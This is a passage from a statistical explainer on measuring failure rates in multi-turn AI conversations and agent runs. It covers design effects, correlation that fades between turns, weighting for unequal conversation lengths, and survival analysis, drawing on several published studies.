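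Schessl's statement that the bias from dependence is "inflation, never deflation" is too strong for failure rates. It may well describe most conversations, but negative correlations also occur in real data. Cochran's *Variance Formula for an Estimate from Cluster Sample* analyses 30 Baltimore households with 104 members. For the proportion who had seen a doctor in the past year, the design effect was 2.63, so the 104 people gave about as much information as 40 independent observations. In several families every member had seen a doctor, and in many others nobody had. For the proportion of males, the variance was 0.00114, less than half the 0.00240 given by the usual formula. Most households form around a married couple and so have at least one man and one woman, which keeps the proportion in each household closer to one half than chance would.

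Software can conceal a negative correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgements by language models, sets any design effect below 1 to 1. This is cautious, because a slightly negative estimate from a small test is often just noise, but a tester whose model really does correct itself will report too much uncertainty.

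Cochran's household example also shows that different estimates from the same dataset can have different design effects. The chapter on design effects in a United Nations handbook on household surveys states this as a general rule, which also applies to comparisons between models. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts. A prompt that makes one model likely to name people tends to do the same for the others, and this shared influence cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's. Grouping by prompt therefore makes the comparison more precise, so multiplying its variance by 5.9 would adjust it in the wrong direction.

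### Is the design effect only a rule of thumb?

Kaur calls the design effect a "variance approximation" and warns against treating the effective sample size as a real number of trials. For conversations of equal length, however, the formula gives the exact variance whenever *ρ* is the true average correlation, because the derivation above uses no approximation and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In the invented data, the failure rates of the 40 conversations have a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 1.3 points, matching the result from the design effect.

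The tester has only an estimate of *ρ*, the ICC. In the invented test, the rough interval for *ρ* is 0.05 to 0.16, which gives design effects from 2.2 to 4.8 and margins of error from ±2.0 to ±3.0 percentage points. Even the smallest margin is well above the naive ±1.35.

Kaur's warning about the effective sample size matters more, because distributions with the same variance can have different shapes. Suppose one model never fails in two thirds of its conversations and fails at 15% of turns in the rest. A second model fails at about 4.5% of turns in nearly all conversations, but in about one conversation in 180 it breaks down and fails at every turn. Both have a per-turn failure rate of 5% and an ICC of 0.105, so at 25 turns per conversation both have a design effect of 3.5. But the first model has at least one failure in 33% of its conversations and the second in 68%. About 80% of 40-conversation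 tests of the second model would include no breakdown. Those tests would show almost no correlation between turns, and the tester would conclude that the naive interval was adequate.

Estimating more than the variance therefore requires a model of how failures are distributed across conversations. For clustered red-team results, Kaur recommends the *beta-binomial* model, in which each conversation (or family of similar prompts) has its own failure probability, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Kaur also advises against using the effective sample size in the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is designed for whole numbers of independent trials. In the invented test, that would mean entering 284 turns and 14.2 failures. The shape of the distribution matters most when a test finds few or no failures, because the bell curve then describes the estimate badly. *Key considerations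 for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* likewise urges care with design effects for small samples and rare outcomes, and suggests simulating the study instead.

For failures that are not very rare, the shortcut seems to work well. Anglin put the effective sample size into the Agresti-Coull interval, a version of the usual interval that works better near 0% and 100%. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, the interval contained the true accuracy in 93.0% of simulated samples. This rose to 94.7% when Anglin allowed for the small number of writers by replacing the 1.96 with a slightly larger value from the *t* distribution. That value depends on the number of clusters. For 40 conversations it is 2.02, which lowers the effective sample size of the invented test from 284 to 267. However, Anglin's writers differed smoothly in accuracy, so the simulation does not show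 how well the method handles a model that rarely breaks down but then fails at every turn.

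## How earlier turns affect later ones, and correlation that fades with distance

The limit on what longer conversations can add is based on the assumption that the correlation between turns does not fade with distance. Whether it fades depends largely on why the turns are alike.

### Shared causes and carry-over

A *shared cause*, such as a scenario about a dangerous drug or a user who keeps pressing for a forbidden answer, affects every turn of a conversation. *Carry-over* is the effect of one reply on later replies, as when a coding agent misreads a file at step 3 and builds on the mistake at step 4. Replacing a bad reply at turn 3 with a good one would lower the risk of failure at turn 4 if there were carry-over, but would not change it if the failures came only from a shared cause.

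Test results alone rarely show whether repeated failures come from a hard scenario or from carry-over between turns, since in both cases a failure at one turn is more likely to be followed by another. In the invented test, the conversation with eight failures may have started from an unusually hard scenario, or from an ordinary one in which the model made an early mistake and stuck to it. Carry-over can also pass through the user, who may become confused after a bad reply and write messages that are harder to answer well. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change the model's earlier replies and keep everything else the same.

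A shared cause that lasts the whole conversation makes distant turns as alike as neighbouring ones. The effect of one turn on later turns may fade after a turn or two, or it may last until the conversation ends.

### Errors in a model's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a deliberately simple task. The model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as failures.

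Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of an error, half of the runs would still be error-free after about 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with answers they wrote in the model's usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. The number of earlier turns was the same each time, so the length of the history alone cannot explain the difference. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

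The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason first, removing the earlier history reduced the effect, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

Because the experimenters chose the errors, this is good evidence that errors in a history can cause more errors. The size of the effect in other settings is less certain, since adding up numbers is an artificial task and many newer models reason before they answer.

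### Carry-over in ordinary tasks

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used more familiar tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and another model, acting as the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models from 2024 and 2025.

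When the instruction was split across several turns, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received it all in one message. The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because the model could attempt an answer at several turns and received credit for its best attempt. When the user put all the pieces into a single message, scores were about 95% of their original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

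The drop alone does not show carry-over, because receiving information late could also make a task harder. In a more informative variant of the experiment, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, so the final message contained the same information as the single-message version. The main difference was that the model had also seen the earlier exchanges, including its own replies. Scores improved but remained below those of the single-message version. Laban and colleagues conclude that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

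They also ran each instruction ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. This gap rose by 112% when the pieces arrived one at a time. All ten runs used the same instruction, so its difficulty cannot explain why some went well and others badly, but random differences in the early turns could. However, the 112% is a poor measure of carry-over, because the gap also grows when the success rate falls. On a task scored right or wrong, ten successes out of ten give a gap of zero and six out of ten give a gap of 100 points, whatever happened during the conversations.

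Another experiment with GPT-4o used 31 instructions and varied the number of pieces they were split into. The gap was 19 points with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Much of the increase therefore came with the second turn.

The two models in the study that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. This is consistent with the running-total experiment, because a model can avoid copying wrong sums and still build on a wrong assumption about what the user wants.

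### What happens when the earlier replies are removed

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges each. Four models answered the users' messages, first with the full history and then with shortened versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. In the table, quality counts as comparable if the shortened history did at least as well statistically, or if the two confidence intervals were at most 10 percentage points apart.

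| What the model saw of the earlier conversation | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---:|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 |
| Only the most recent exchange | 3 of 4 |
| Only the user messages | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

Deleting the earlier replies modestly hurt three of the four models and did not hurt the fourth. For most of the models, the most recent exchange contained nearly everything useful. About 36% of user messages could be answered without any history. In conversations like these, many failures should have little to do with what happened ten turns earlier.

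Earlier replies sometimes made later ones worse. Huang and colleagues had another model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. In one example of the problem, a user asked for code that used a different statistical method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. The check flagged 104 replies (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%).

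These two rates show that flagged replies cluster within conversations. With about five replies per conversation, independent flags at a rate of 14.3% would have appeared in about 53% of conversations, but they appeared in only 39.3%. Under the beta-binomial model, this corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.2. It is one of the few available figures for turns within a single model's conversations, although it relies on an automated judge and mixes many topics.

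GPT-5.2 wrote each reply from the recorded conversation, in which the earlier replies came from the original chatbot, so the bunching cannot come from one GPT-5.2 reply affecting the next. More likely, a flawed reply early in the record remained visible at every later turn. A single bad reply can then affect the rest of a conversation much as a shared cause would.

The team then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers for the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories. None of the new answers was flagged, so the content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than their length. But the result may exaggerate the effect, because some of the 96 would probably not have been flagged again even with the original history.

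Earlier turns may also lead a conversation into a lasting pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that open-ended discussions between models develop stable sets of behaviours that do not depend on the topic. If one of those behaviours counts as a failure, the correlation between turns would not fade with distance once the conversation has settled into it.

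### Lag-1 autocorrelation

The *lag-1 autocorrelation*, written *r*, is the correlation between one turn and the next. The lag-2 autocorrelation is the correlation between turns two apart, and so on. In the simplest model of fading, the *first-order autoregressive pattern*, turns *d* apart have a correlation of *r* to the power *d*. If *r* is 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 between turns two apart, 0.125 at three and about 0.001 at ten.

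Failures follow this pattern if the chance of a failure depends only on whether the previous turn failed. With an overall failure rate of 5% and an *r* of 0.5, a turn fails with probability 52.5% after a failure and 2.5% after a success. The difference between these probabilities is *r*. The risk is 29% two turns after a failure, 8% after five turns, and almost back to 5% after ten.

The effective sample size follows from the variance formula used for the design effect. A conversation of *m* turns has *m* − *d* pairs of turns that are *d* apart. Each pair counts twice, so the design effect is

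$$D = 1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{d}{m}\right)r^d$$

In a long conversation, *d*/*m* is close to zero at the short distances where *r* to the power *d* still matters. The sum is then close to *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …, which equals *r*/(1−*r*). This gives

$$D \approx 1+\frac{2r}{1-r} = \frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where *n* is the total number of turns and *n*_eff the effective sample size. With an *r* of 0.5, the turns are worth about a third of their number.

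### Why longer conversations help only if correlation fades

Suppose two models are tested in conversations of 25 turns, and neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.5 for both. For the first model, the correlation fades in the first-order pattern. For the second, it is 0.5 between any two turns of a conversation. The exact sum gives a design effect of 2.8 for the first model (the approximation for long conversations gives 3) and 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13 for the second. Forty conversations would provide about 352 effective turns for the first model and 77 for the second, although the lag-1 autocorrelation is the same.

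The difference grows as the conversation gets longer. The table shows how many effective turns one conversation provides, including an intermediate case where the correlation falls from 0.5 towards 0.05 instead of zero.

| Turns in the conversation | Correlation fades to zero | Correlation fades to 0.05 | Correlation stays at 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
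| 100 | 34 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 19 | 2.0 |

When the correlation fades to zero, turns that are far apart are almost independent. A long conversation then behaves like several shorter ones placed end to end, and every three additional turns add about one effective turn. When the correlation stays at 0.5 at every distance, the limit described earlier applies, and a conversation never provides more than two effective turns.

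The intermediate case is probably the most realistic, since a conversation can have both carry-over that fades and a scenario that stays the same. Even a lasting correlation of 0.05 dominates in a long enough conversation. It reduces the effective number of turns by about two in a conversation of 25 turns, but by more than 300 in one of 1,000.

Fading correlation also lowers the ICC as conversations get longer. The same first-order pattern with an *r* of 0.5 gives an ICC of 0.31 in conversations of 5 turns, 0.08 at 25 turns and 0.02 at 100.

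### Finding the pattern in test results

The invented test so far records only how many failures each conversation had. Those counts are enough to calculate the design effect of 3.5, but not to show how correlation changes with distance, which depends on the order of the turns.

The 40 conversations contain 960 pairs of neighbouring turns and 600 pairs of turns that are ten apart. If failures fall at random positions within each conversation, both turns should fail in about 7 of the neighbouring pairs and about 4 of the pairs ten apart. These are nearly equal shares, so the correlation should be about 0.10 at both distances and not fade.

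Now suppose the failures in each conversation come in one unbroken run. Both turns then fail in 36 of the 960 neighbouring pairs, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.74. The correlation has completely faded at a distance of ten turns, because the longest run has eight failures and so no two failures are that far apart.

Both arrangements have the same 88 pairs of failures, so they give the same interval for the existing test, 2.5% to 7.5%. They predict different precision for longer conversations. If the correlation stays constant, 40 conversations of 100 turns would provide the 351 effective turns calculated earlier, with a margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points. A first-order pattern that fits the same design effect needs an *r* of about 0.58 and would provide about 1,080 effective turns, with a margin of ±1.3 points.

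The tester should measure these correlations around the overall failure rate of 5%. Many programs instead use each conversation's own average, which removes the differences between conversations that a shared cause produces. If some conversations have a higher failure rate than others but turns within each are otherwise independent, the lag-1 autocorrelation measured this way would be about −0.04. The formula would then put the effective sample size slightly above 1,000 instead of the correct 284. The calculation is also impossible for the 26 conversations with no failures, because their scores do not vary.

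A trend can mislead in the opposite direction, because if the failure rate rises steadily over every conversation, late turns will resemble one another even without carry-over. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, for example, unsafe replies were far more common at the second turn than at the first. Subtracting the average failure rate at each turn number removes the trend.

With only 50 failures, estimates of the correlation at individual distances will be imprecise. They can show whether the correlation drops sharply within a few turns, but probably not whether it settles at zero or at 0.05. The tester doesn't need to know this to compute a confidence interval for a finished test, because methods that group turns by conversation allow for any pattern of correlation within a conversation.

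### Schessl's study of 202 conversations

Schessl has made the most detailed study of autocorrelation between turns. It covers 202 conversations between German-speaking users and four chatbots. Each conversation has between 11 and 507 pairs of user message and reply, for a total of 11,639 pairs. A language model labelled the replies for signs of manipulation, such as quietly redefining a term, and Schessl looked for correlations between his 66 metrics and three types of label.

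His procedure has two stages. The first treats all turns as independent and keeps the correlations that are statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of tests. The second repeats the test with two corrections for dependence. One reduces the sample size according to the autocorrelation, and the other resamples whole conversations. He keeps a finding only if it is significant under both corrections.

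Schessl published the study in April 2026 and later revised it substantially:

| | April 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 5 | 4 |
| Range of average lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.057 to 0.928 | −0.393 to 0.922 |
| Significant when turns count as independent | 81 | 65 |
| Still significant after correction | 47 | 35 |
| Share that did not survive | 42% | 46% |
| Replication of findings that survived | 57% | 28.6% |
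| Replication of findings that did not | 30% | 9.5% |

The last two rows come from 50 conversations that Schessl set aside to check the findings from the other 152. The revised version uses a strict definition of replication, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. With an alternative preparation of the data, the share of findings that do not survive falls from 46% to 36%.

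Both versions support the warning that treating turns as independent can produce far too many significant results. The exact share is much less certain, because one of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. Conversations with the same user may resemble one another in topic and style, and neither correction allows for this. The results may therefore describe that user's conversations more than conversations in general.

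Schessl's measure of autocorrelation also has the weakness described above. He calculates it within each conversation and then averages the results, which misses differences between conversations. Resampling whole conversations captures those differences, so requiring both corrections is a sensible safeguard.

The correction in the April version also used only the metric's autocorrelation. That of the failures is enough for a failure rate, but a correlation between a metric and a label requires the autocorrelation of both. If the metric has an autocorrelation of *r*₁ and the label one of *r*₂, and both follow the first-order pattern, the product *r*₁*r*₂ replaces *r* in the formula. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the 11,639 pairs are equivalent to about 5,600 independent ones, whereas a formula that uses only the metric gives about 2,050.

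The April version corrected only for autocorrelation in the metric. It incorrectly stated that an uncorrected test would produce about 70% false positives for a highly autocorrelated metric if the labels were assigned at random. With random labels, *r*₂ is zero, so the uncorrected test has the usual false-positive rate of about 5%. The revised version corrects for autocorrelation in both series. In its simulations, the uncorrected test produced up to 70.6% false positives when both series were autocorrelated, compared with at most 6.2% for the new procedure.

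### What the failed findings mean

The April version goes too far in calling the findings that failed the correction for dependence "artifacts". The correction widens the confidence interval, so a real but weak effect may no longer be distinguishable from zero. Of the 30 findings in the April data that failed the correction, 9 were significant in the same direction in the 50 new conversations. If none of the 30 had been real, chance would have produced about one.

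Findings that survived the correction replicated more often, but this is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems. Any stricter test tends to select stronger effects, which are more likely to replicate. Requiring a smaller *p*-value in the uncorrected test might have produced a similar difference. The findings also share the same conversations and often use related metrics, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent findings would.

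A high autocorrelation does not reliably identify the findings that will fail. In the April data, all three findings for metrics averaged over several recent turns survived, even though their autocorrelation was 0.91. Both findings for metrics based on text compression failed, with an autocorrelation of only 0.11. Five findings are too few to support a rule, including Schessl's suggestion to treat every metric with an autocorrelation above 0.5 as suspect.

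The revised autocorrelations also include a counterexample to his "inflation, never deflation" claim. For one series, with an autocorrelation of −0.393, the formula gives an effective sample size 2.3 times the actual one.

In the revised version, Schessl applied the procedure to three public collections of conversations with human labels. All findings survived the correction in two of the collections, and only 5.3% failed in the third, so the 46% is not a typical figure. A correction may also change the precision of a result without changing whether it is significant. For 24 correlations in a set of counselling dialogues, Schessl's intervals were typically 1.7 times as wide when he resampled whole recordings instead of single utterances, which is equivalent to a design effect of about 3.

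### Scores that create their own autocorrelation

Some of the highest autocorrelations in Schessl's data, such as those of the running totals, come from how he constructed the metrics. Smoothing also raises autocorrelation. In the April version, averaging each value of one metric with earlier ones doubled its correlation with the manipulation label from 0.08 to 0.16, but raised its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70.

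Testers can create the same problem by the way they score failures. If a judge decides at every turn whether the conversation *so far* contains a failure, one bad reply at turn 5 makes every later score a failure too. A 25-turn conversation then has 21 recorded failures, though the model made only one mistake. Scoring each reply only on whether it adds a new failure avoids this.

The judge can also contribute to the correlation when it scores turns separately. In Schessl's study, it read the complete conversation and then labelled the turns in blocks of 30. An overall impression that the conversation was manipulative could have influenced many of its labels. A tester can check for this by having the judge rescore a sample of replies in separate requests, each with only the context needed to understand the reply. If the correlation falls sharply, some of it probably came from the judge.

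Schessl's survey of earlier research, which found that 26 of 30 papers ignore dependence between turns, is also less systematic than it appears. He describes the papers as coming from six major conferences between 2020 and 2025, but his list includes a paper from a security conference, a preprint and an industry report. His count is therefore not an estimate for the whole field. The other four papers address the order of turns in their model designs but do not correct their significance tests for it.

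## Conversations of unequal length and conversations that end at a failure

All 40 conversations in the invented test have 25 turns, but real conversations, like those in Schessl's study, vary in length. Suppose a second invented test also has 40 conversations, 1,000 turns and 50 failures, but 30 of the conversations have 10 turns and no failures, and the other 10 have 70 turns and five failures each. The tester can now calculate three failure rates:

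| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Per-turn rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% | How many of the model's replies are bad? |
| Average of the conversations' own rates | (30 × 0% + 10 × 7.1%) / 40 | 1.8% | What share of the replies is bad in an average conversation? |
| Per-conversation rate | 10 / 40 | 25% | How many conversations contain a bad reply? |

The per-turn failure rate equals the average of the conversations' own failure rates when all conversations have the same length. The two can differ when lengths vary, because the per-turn rate gives a 70-turn conversation seven times the weight of a 10-turn one. The per-turn rate suits a company that has to review the bad replies, since long conversations produce more of them. The average is better if each conversation comes from a different user and every user matters equally.

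Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or villages, to a treatment. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines for such trials, distinguishes an average that weights every individual equally from one that weights every cluster equally. The second is for questions about the clusters themselves.

The per-turn rate also depends on the mix of conversation lengths. If real users held twice as many short conversations for every long one, the rate would be 3.8% instead of 5%, even though the model behaved the same way.

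### What unequal length costs in precision

Unequal lengths usually make the per-turn rate less precise. If *M* is the mean length and CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the lengths divided by *M*), the design effect is

$$D = 1 + \big[(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)\,M - 1\big]\rho$$

*An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* credits this approach to Eldridge and colleagues. The approach is convenient for planning because it doesn't require knowing the length of each conversation.

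The formula follows from the earlier derivation. A conversation of *m* turns contributes *m*(*m*−1) covariances, so the total depends on the average of *m*², which is *M*²(1+CV²), where *M* is the mean length. The equal-length formula therefore still holds with *m* replaced by (1+CV²)*M*, which is the conversation length averaged over turns. In the second test, 700 turns belong to conversations of 70 turns and 300 to conversations of 10, so the average over turns is 52, about twice the mean length of 25.

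With a mean length of 25 turns, a CV of 1 and an ICC of 0.105, the design effect is about 6.1, compared with 3.5 when all conversations are the same length. The 1,000 turns then give as much information as 163 independent turns instead of 284, and the margin of error grows from ±2.5 to ±3.3 percentage points.

*Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* notes that the loss depends on how the analysis weights the clusters, and that this simple adjustment is for analyses that weight individuals equally. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the formula overestimates the sample that most individual-level analyses need. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* describes Kerry and Bland's comparison of three ways to weight the clusters: equally, by size, or to minimize the variance. Minimum-variance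 weighting needed the smallest sample.

The next table applies the three weightings to the conversation lengths in the second test, which have a CV of 1.04. The calculation assumes for now that the failure rate is unrelated to length.

| Weighting | Effective turns, ICC 0.01 | Effective turns, ICC 0.105 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every turn counts equally | 662 | 157 |
| Every conversation counts equally | 456 | 228 |
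| Weights that minimise the variance | 689 | 239 |
| For comparison: 40 conversations of 25 turns | 806 | 284 |

When the intraclass correlation (ICC) is high, most turns in a long conversation add little information, so counting them all in full gives long conversations too much influence. When the ICC is low, nearly every turn adds new information, so giving a 70-turn conversation no more weight than a 10-turn one wastes data.

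### When length is related to failure

Choosing weights for precision is safe only if long and short conversations have the same failure rate. In the second test, however, the rate is 7.1% in the long conversations and zero in the short ones. The minimum-variance weights for an ICC of 0.105 would give a failure rate of 2.5%, which is neither the rate across all replies nor the average rate per conversation.

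Regression software can apply such weights without the user noticing. In a simulation in *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, the true odds ratio was 0.84 to 0.85 with equal weight for individuals and 0.89 to 0.90 with equal weight for clusters. Methods designed for either target estimated that target without bias. Generalised estimating equations without extra weights, a common regression method for clustered data, gave 0.92 to 0.93, above both true values.

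Statisticians call cluster size *informative* when the outcome is related to the number of observations in the cluster. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of pregnant animals exposed to a toxic substance. The most sensitive mothers may lose more foetuses, and so have smaller litters, while more of their surviving pups have birth defects. Conversations with failures can be shorter or longer than others, because users may leave after a bad reply or stay to argue. Hard tasks also tend to take an agent more steps.

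Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) proposed a remedy that uses one observation per cluster in each draw. The tester picks one turn at random from each conversation, calculates the failure rate from those 40 turns as if they were independent, repeats this many times, and averages the results. *Multiple outputation* extends the idea to other statistics. Its variance estimate is the average of the ordinary variances minus the variance of the estimates across draws, because each ordinary variance includes variation from the random choice of turns, which averaging over many draws removes.

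In the second test, 48% of the draws would contain no failures. The average over many draws would still approach 1.8%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003) reached the same goal with less computation by weighting each turn by the inverse of its conversation's length. Each turn in a 70-turn conversation gets a weight of 1/70, so the whole conversation has a weight of 1. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* combines these weights with standard errors that allow for clustering. For a simple failure rate, the tester can average the 40 conversations' failure rates and divide their standard deviation by √40. This gives the same standard error of 0.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.8%.

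Inverse-length weighting changes which population the failure rate describes, but doesn't correct a bias in the per-turn rate. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, explain that the unweighted analysis describes the population of all members (here, turns), while the weighted one describes a typical member of a typical cluster (here, a conversation). A tester should choose between them based on the question being studied, before seeing which gives the lower rate.

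Analysts must also decide what to assume about turns that never took place. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) distinguishes between data that someone could have collected and data that do not exist, such as the cognitive function of a person who has died. If a tester cuts off a conversation after 25 turns to save money, it makes sense to ask how the model would have done at turn 30. But there may be no meaningful turn 30 if an agent has deleted the database it was working on.

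### Runs that stop at the first failure

Some tests end a run as soon as the agent fails. The run's length then depends on the failure, which makes inverse-length weighting badly misleading. A run that fails at its first turn has a failure rate of 100%, and one that fails at its tenth has a rate of 10%. If every turn carries a 5% risk and the tester stops successful runs after 25 turns, the average of the runs' own rates is about 15%.

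Dividing failures by turns works much better. The *hazard*, *h*, is the probability of failing at a turn if the run has had no failure before it. The turns *at risk* are all the turns that runs actually reached, including the one where they failed. If the hazard is the same at every turn of every run, a run that fails at turn *t* has probability (1−*h*)^(*t*−1) × *h*, and a run that reaches a limit of *L* turns without failing has probability (1−*h*)^*L*. Multiplying these over all runs gives

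$$h^{F}(1-h)^{N-F}$$

where *F* is the number of failures and *N* the number of turns at risk. This is also the likelihood for *N* independent trials, and its maximum is at *F*/*N*. The naive standard error is about right too, because a run that has survived so far gives no further information about its next turn. With a hazard of 5% and a limit of 25 turns, 40 runs would on average produce about 29 failures in 578 turns at risk, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. No design effect is needed.

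### Why the risk can appear to fall

The result changes if some runs are riskier than others. Suppose half of 1,000 runs have a hazard of 10% at every turn, and the other half have a hazard of 1%.

| Turn | Fragile runs still going | Sturdy runs still going | Pooled hazard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 328 | 480 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 194 | 457 | 3.7% |
| 15 | 114 | 434 | 2.9% |
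| 20 | 68 | 413 | 2.3% |

The hazard never changes within any run. The pooled hazard falls because the fragile runs fail early and leave mostly sturdy ones behind. Someone who sees only the last column could easily conclude that the model becomes safer as a run goes on. They might relax supervision after turn 15, although a fragile run that reaches turn 20 is as likely to fail there as it was at turn 1.

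Failures divided by turns at risk then depends on the turn limit as well as the model. In this example it is 5.1% if the tester stops runs after 5 turns, 3.9% after 20 and 2.2% after 100. The rate also gives poor forecasts. A constant hazard of 3.9% implies that only 1.8% of runs would get through 100 turns without a failure, but 18% would.

The *survival curve* shows the share of runs with no failure up to each turn, which avoids the problem of summarising all turns in one number. In the example it is 47% after 20 turns, whether the tester stops runs at 20 turns or at 100. *Survival analysis* treats runs that end early without a failure as *censored*, meaning they count as at risk until they end. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the curve by multiplying the probabilities of surviving each turn. It assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to their risk. If easy tasks finish first,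 the runs least likely to fail leave early, and the pooled hazard may rise even though no run becomes riskier.

### A survival analysis of 84,540 runs

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes with eight models. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could wait for a larger reward at the end or take a small one immediately, which counted as a failure and ended the episode.

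Of all episodes, 14,025 (16.6%) ended in a failure. The paper's headline figure is 17.6%, which matches the average over its 512 combinations of model and experimental condition. Both figures are correct, but the first gives each episode equal weight and the second gives each combination equal weight.

About 6.2% of agents failed at the first step, and the published rates imply an average hazard of about 0.7% at each of the other 19 steps. Much of this drop could come from fragile combinations of model and experimental condition failing at the first step. Of the failures the team could classify by stated reason, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and only 15 from GPT-4o-mini. One experimental condition raised the odds of failing at any given step to 8.65 times those in its comparison condition.

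Some individual models had nearly flat hazard curves, and others had an early peak. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small also became more likely to fail late in the episode, which the pooled curve does not show.

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the effects with a logistic regression that has one row for each step an agent reached and separate terms for the step number, the model and the conditions. Treating the rows as independent is reasonable if these terms capture the important differences between episodes, for the same reason as in the constant-hazard case. But in half of the conditions the agents could see what other agents had done, so episodes from the same group may not be independent.

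*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied 36,951 turns from nine models and recorded when a model first abandoned a correct answer. It treated conversations that lasted eight turns without a failure as censored, and clustered the standard errors in its main regression by conversation. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average.

The selection described above may explain one of Li and colleagues' findings. Accumulated change over a conversation was associated with a lower hazard, while sudden change of the same kind was associated with a higher one. They call the accumulated change "genuinely protective" and suggest that models adapt to it. However, conversations that have come through a lot of change without failing are likely to be those less prone to failure, and would have a lower hazard even if no model adapted. A second type of regression gave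 the same result, but it used summaries of whole conversations. If the totals in these summaries stop at the first failure, conversations that last longer will have higher totals simply because change had more time to accumulate.

### Do agents become safer as a task goes on?

The same problem also arises in the debate over how long a task AI agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how often agents succeed at tasks that take people different amounts of time. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard of failure for each minute a person would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time at tasks about a third as long.

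Hamilton (2026) fitted the METR data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton concluded that models do not accumulate errors and "in fact they get better over time", though he warned that longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found this convincing and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

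But these curves compare different tasks instead of following each task from beginning to end, so a falling curve can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. In one of his simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted shape was 0.532. No amount of data of this kind could distinguish a falling hazard from differences between tasks.

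Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during the task. In the earlier example, suppose the scenario is what makes a run fragile, and the tester runs every scenario twice for 10 turns. Both runs succeed with probability 0.9²⁰ in a fragile scenario and 0.99²⁰ in a sturdy one, for an average of 47%. This is the same as the share of single runs that get through 20 turns. If each scenario's hazard is constant, two successes at one length are as likely as one success at twice that length. If the hazard falls during a task, a single run with the same chance of success as the pair is more than twice as long as each run in the pair, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

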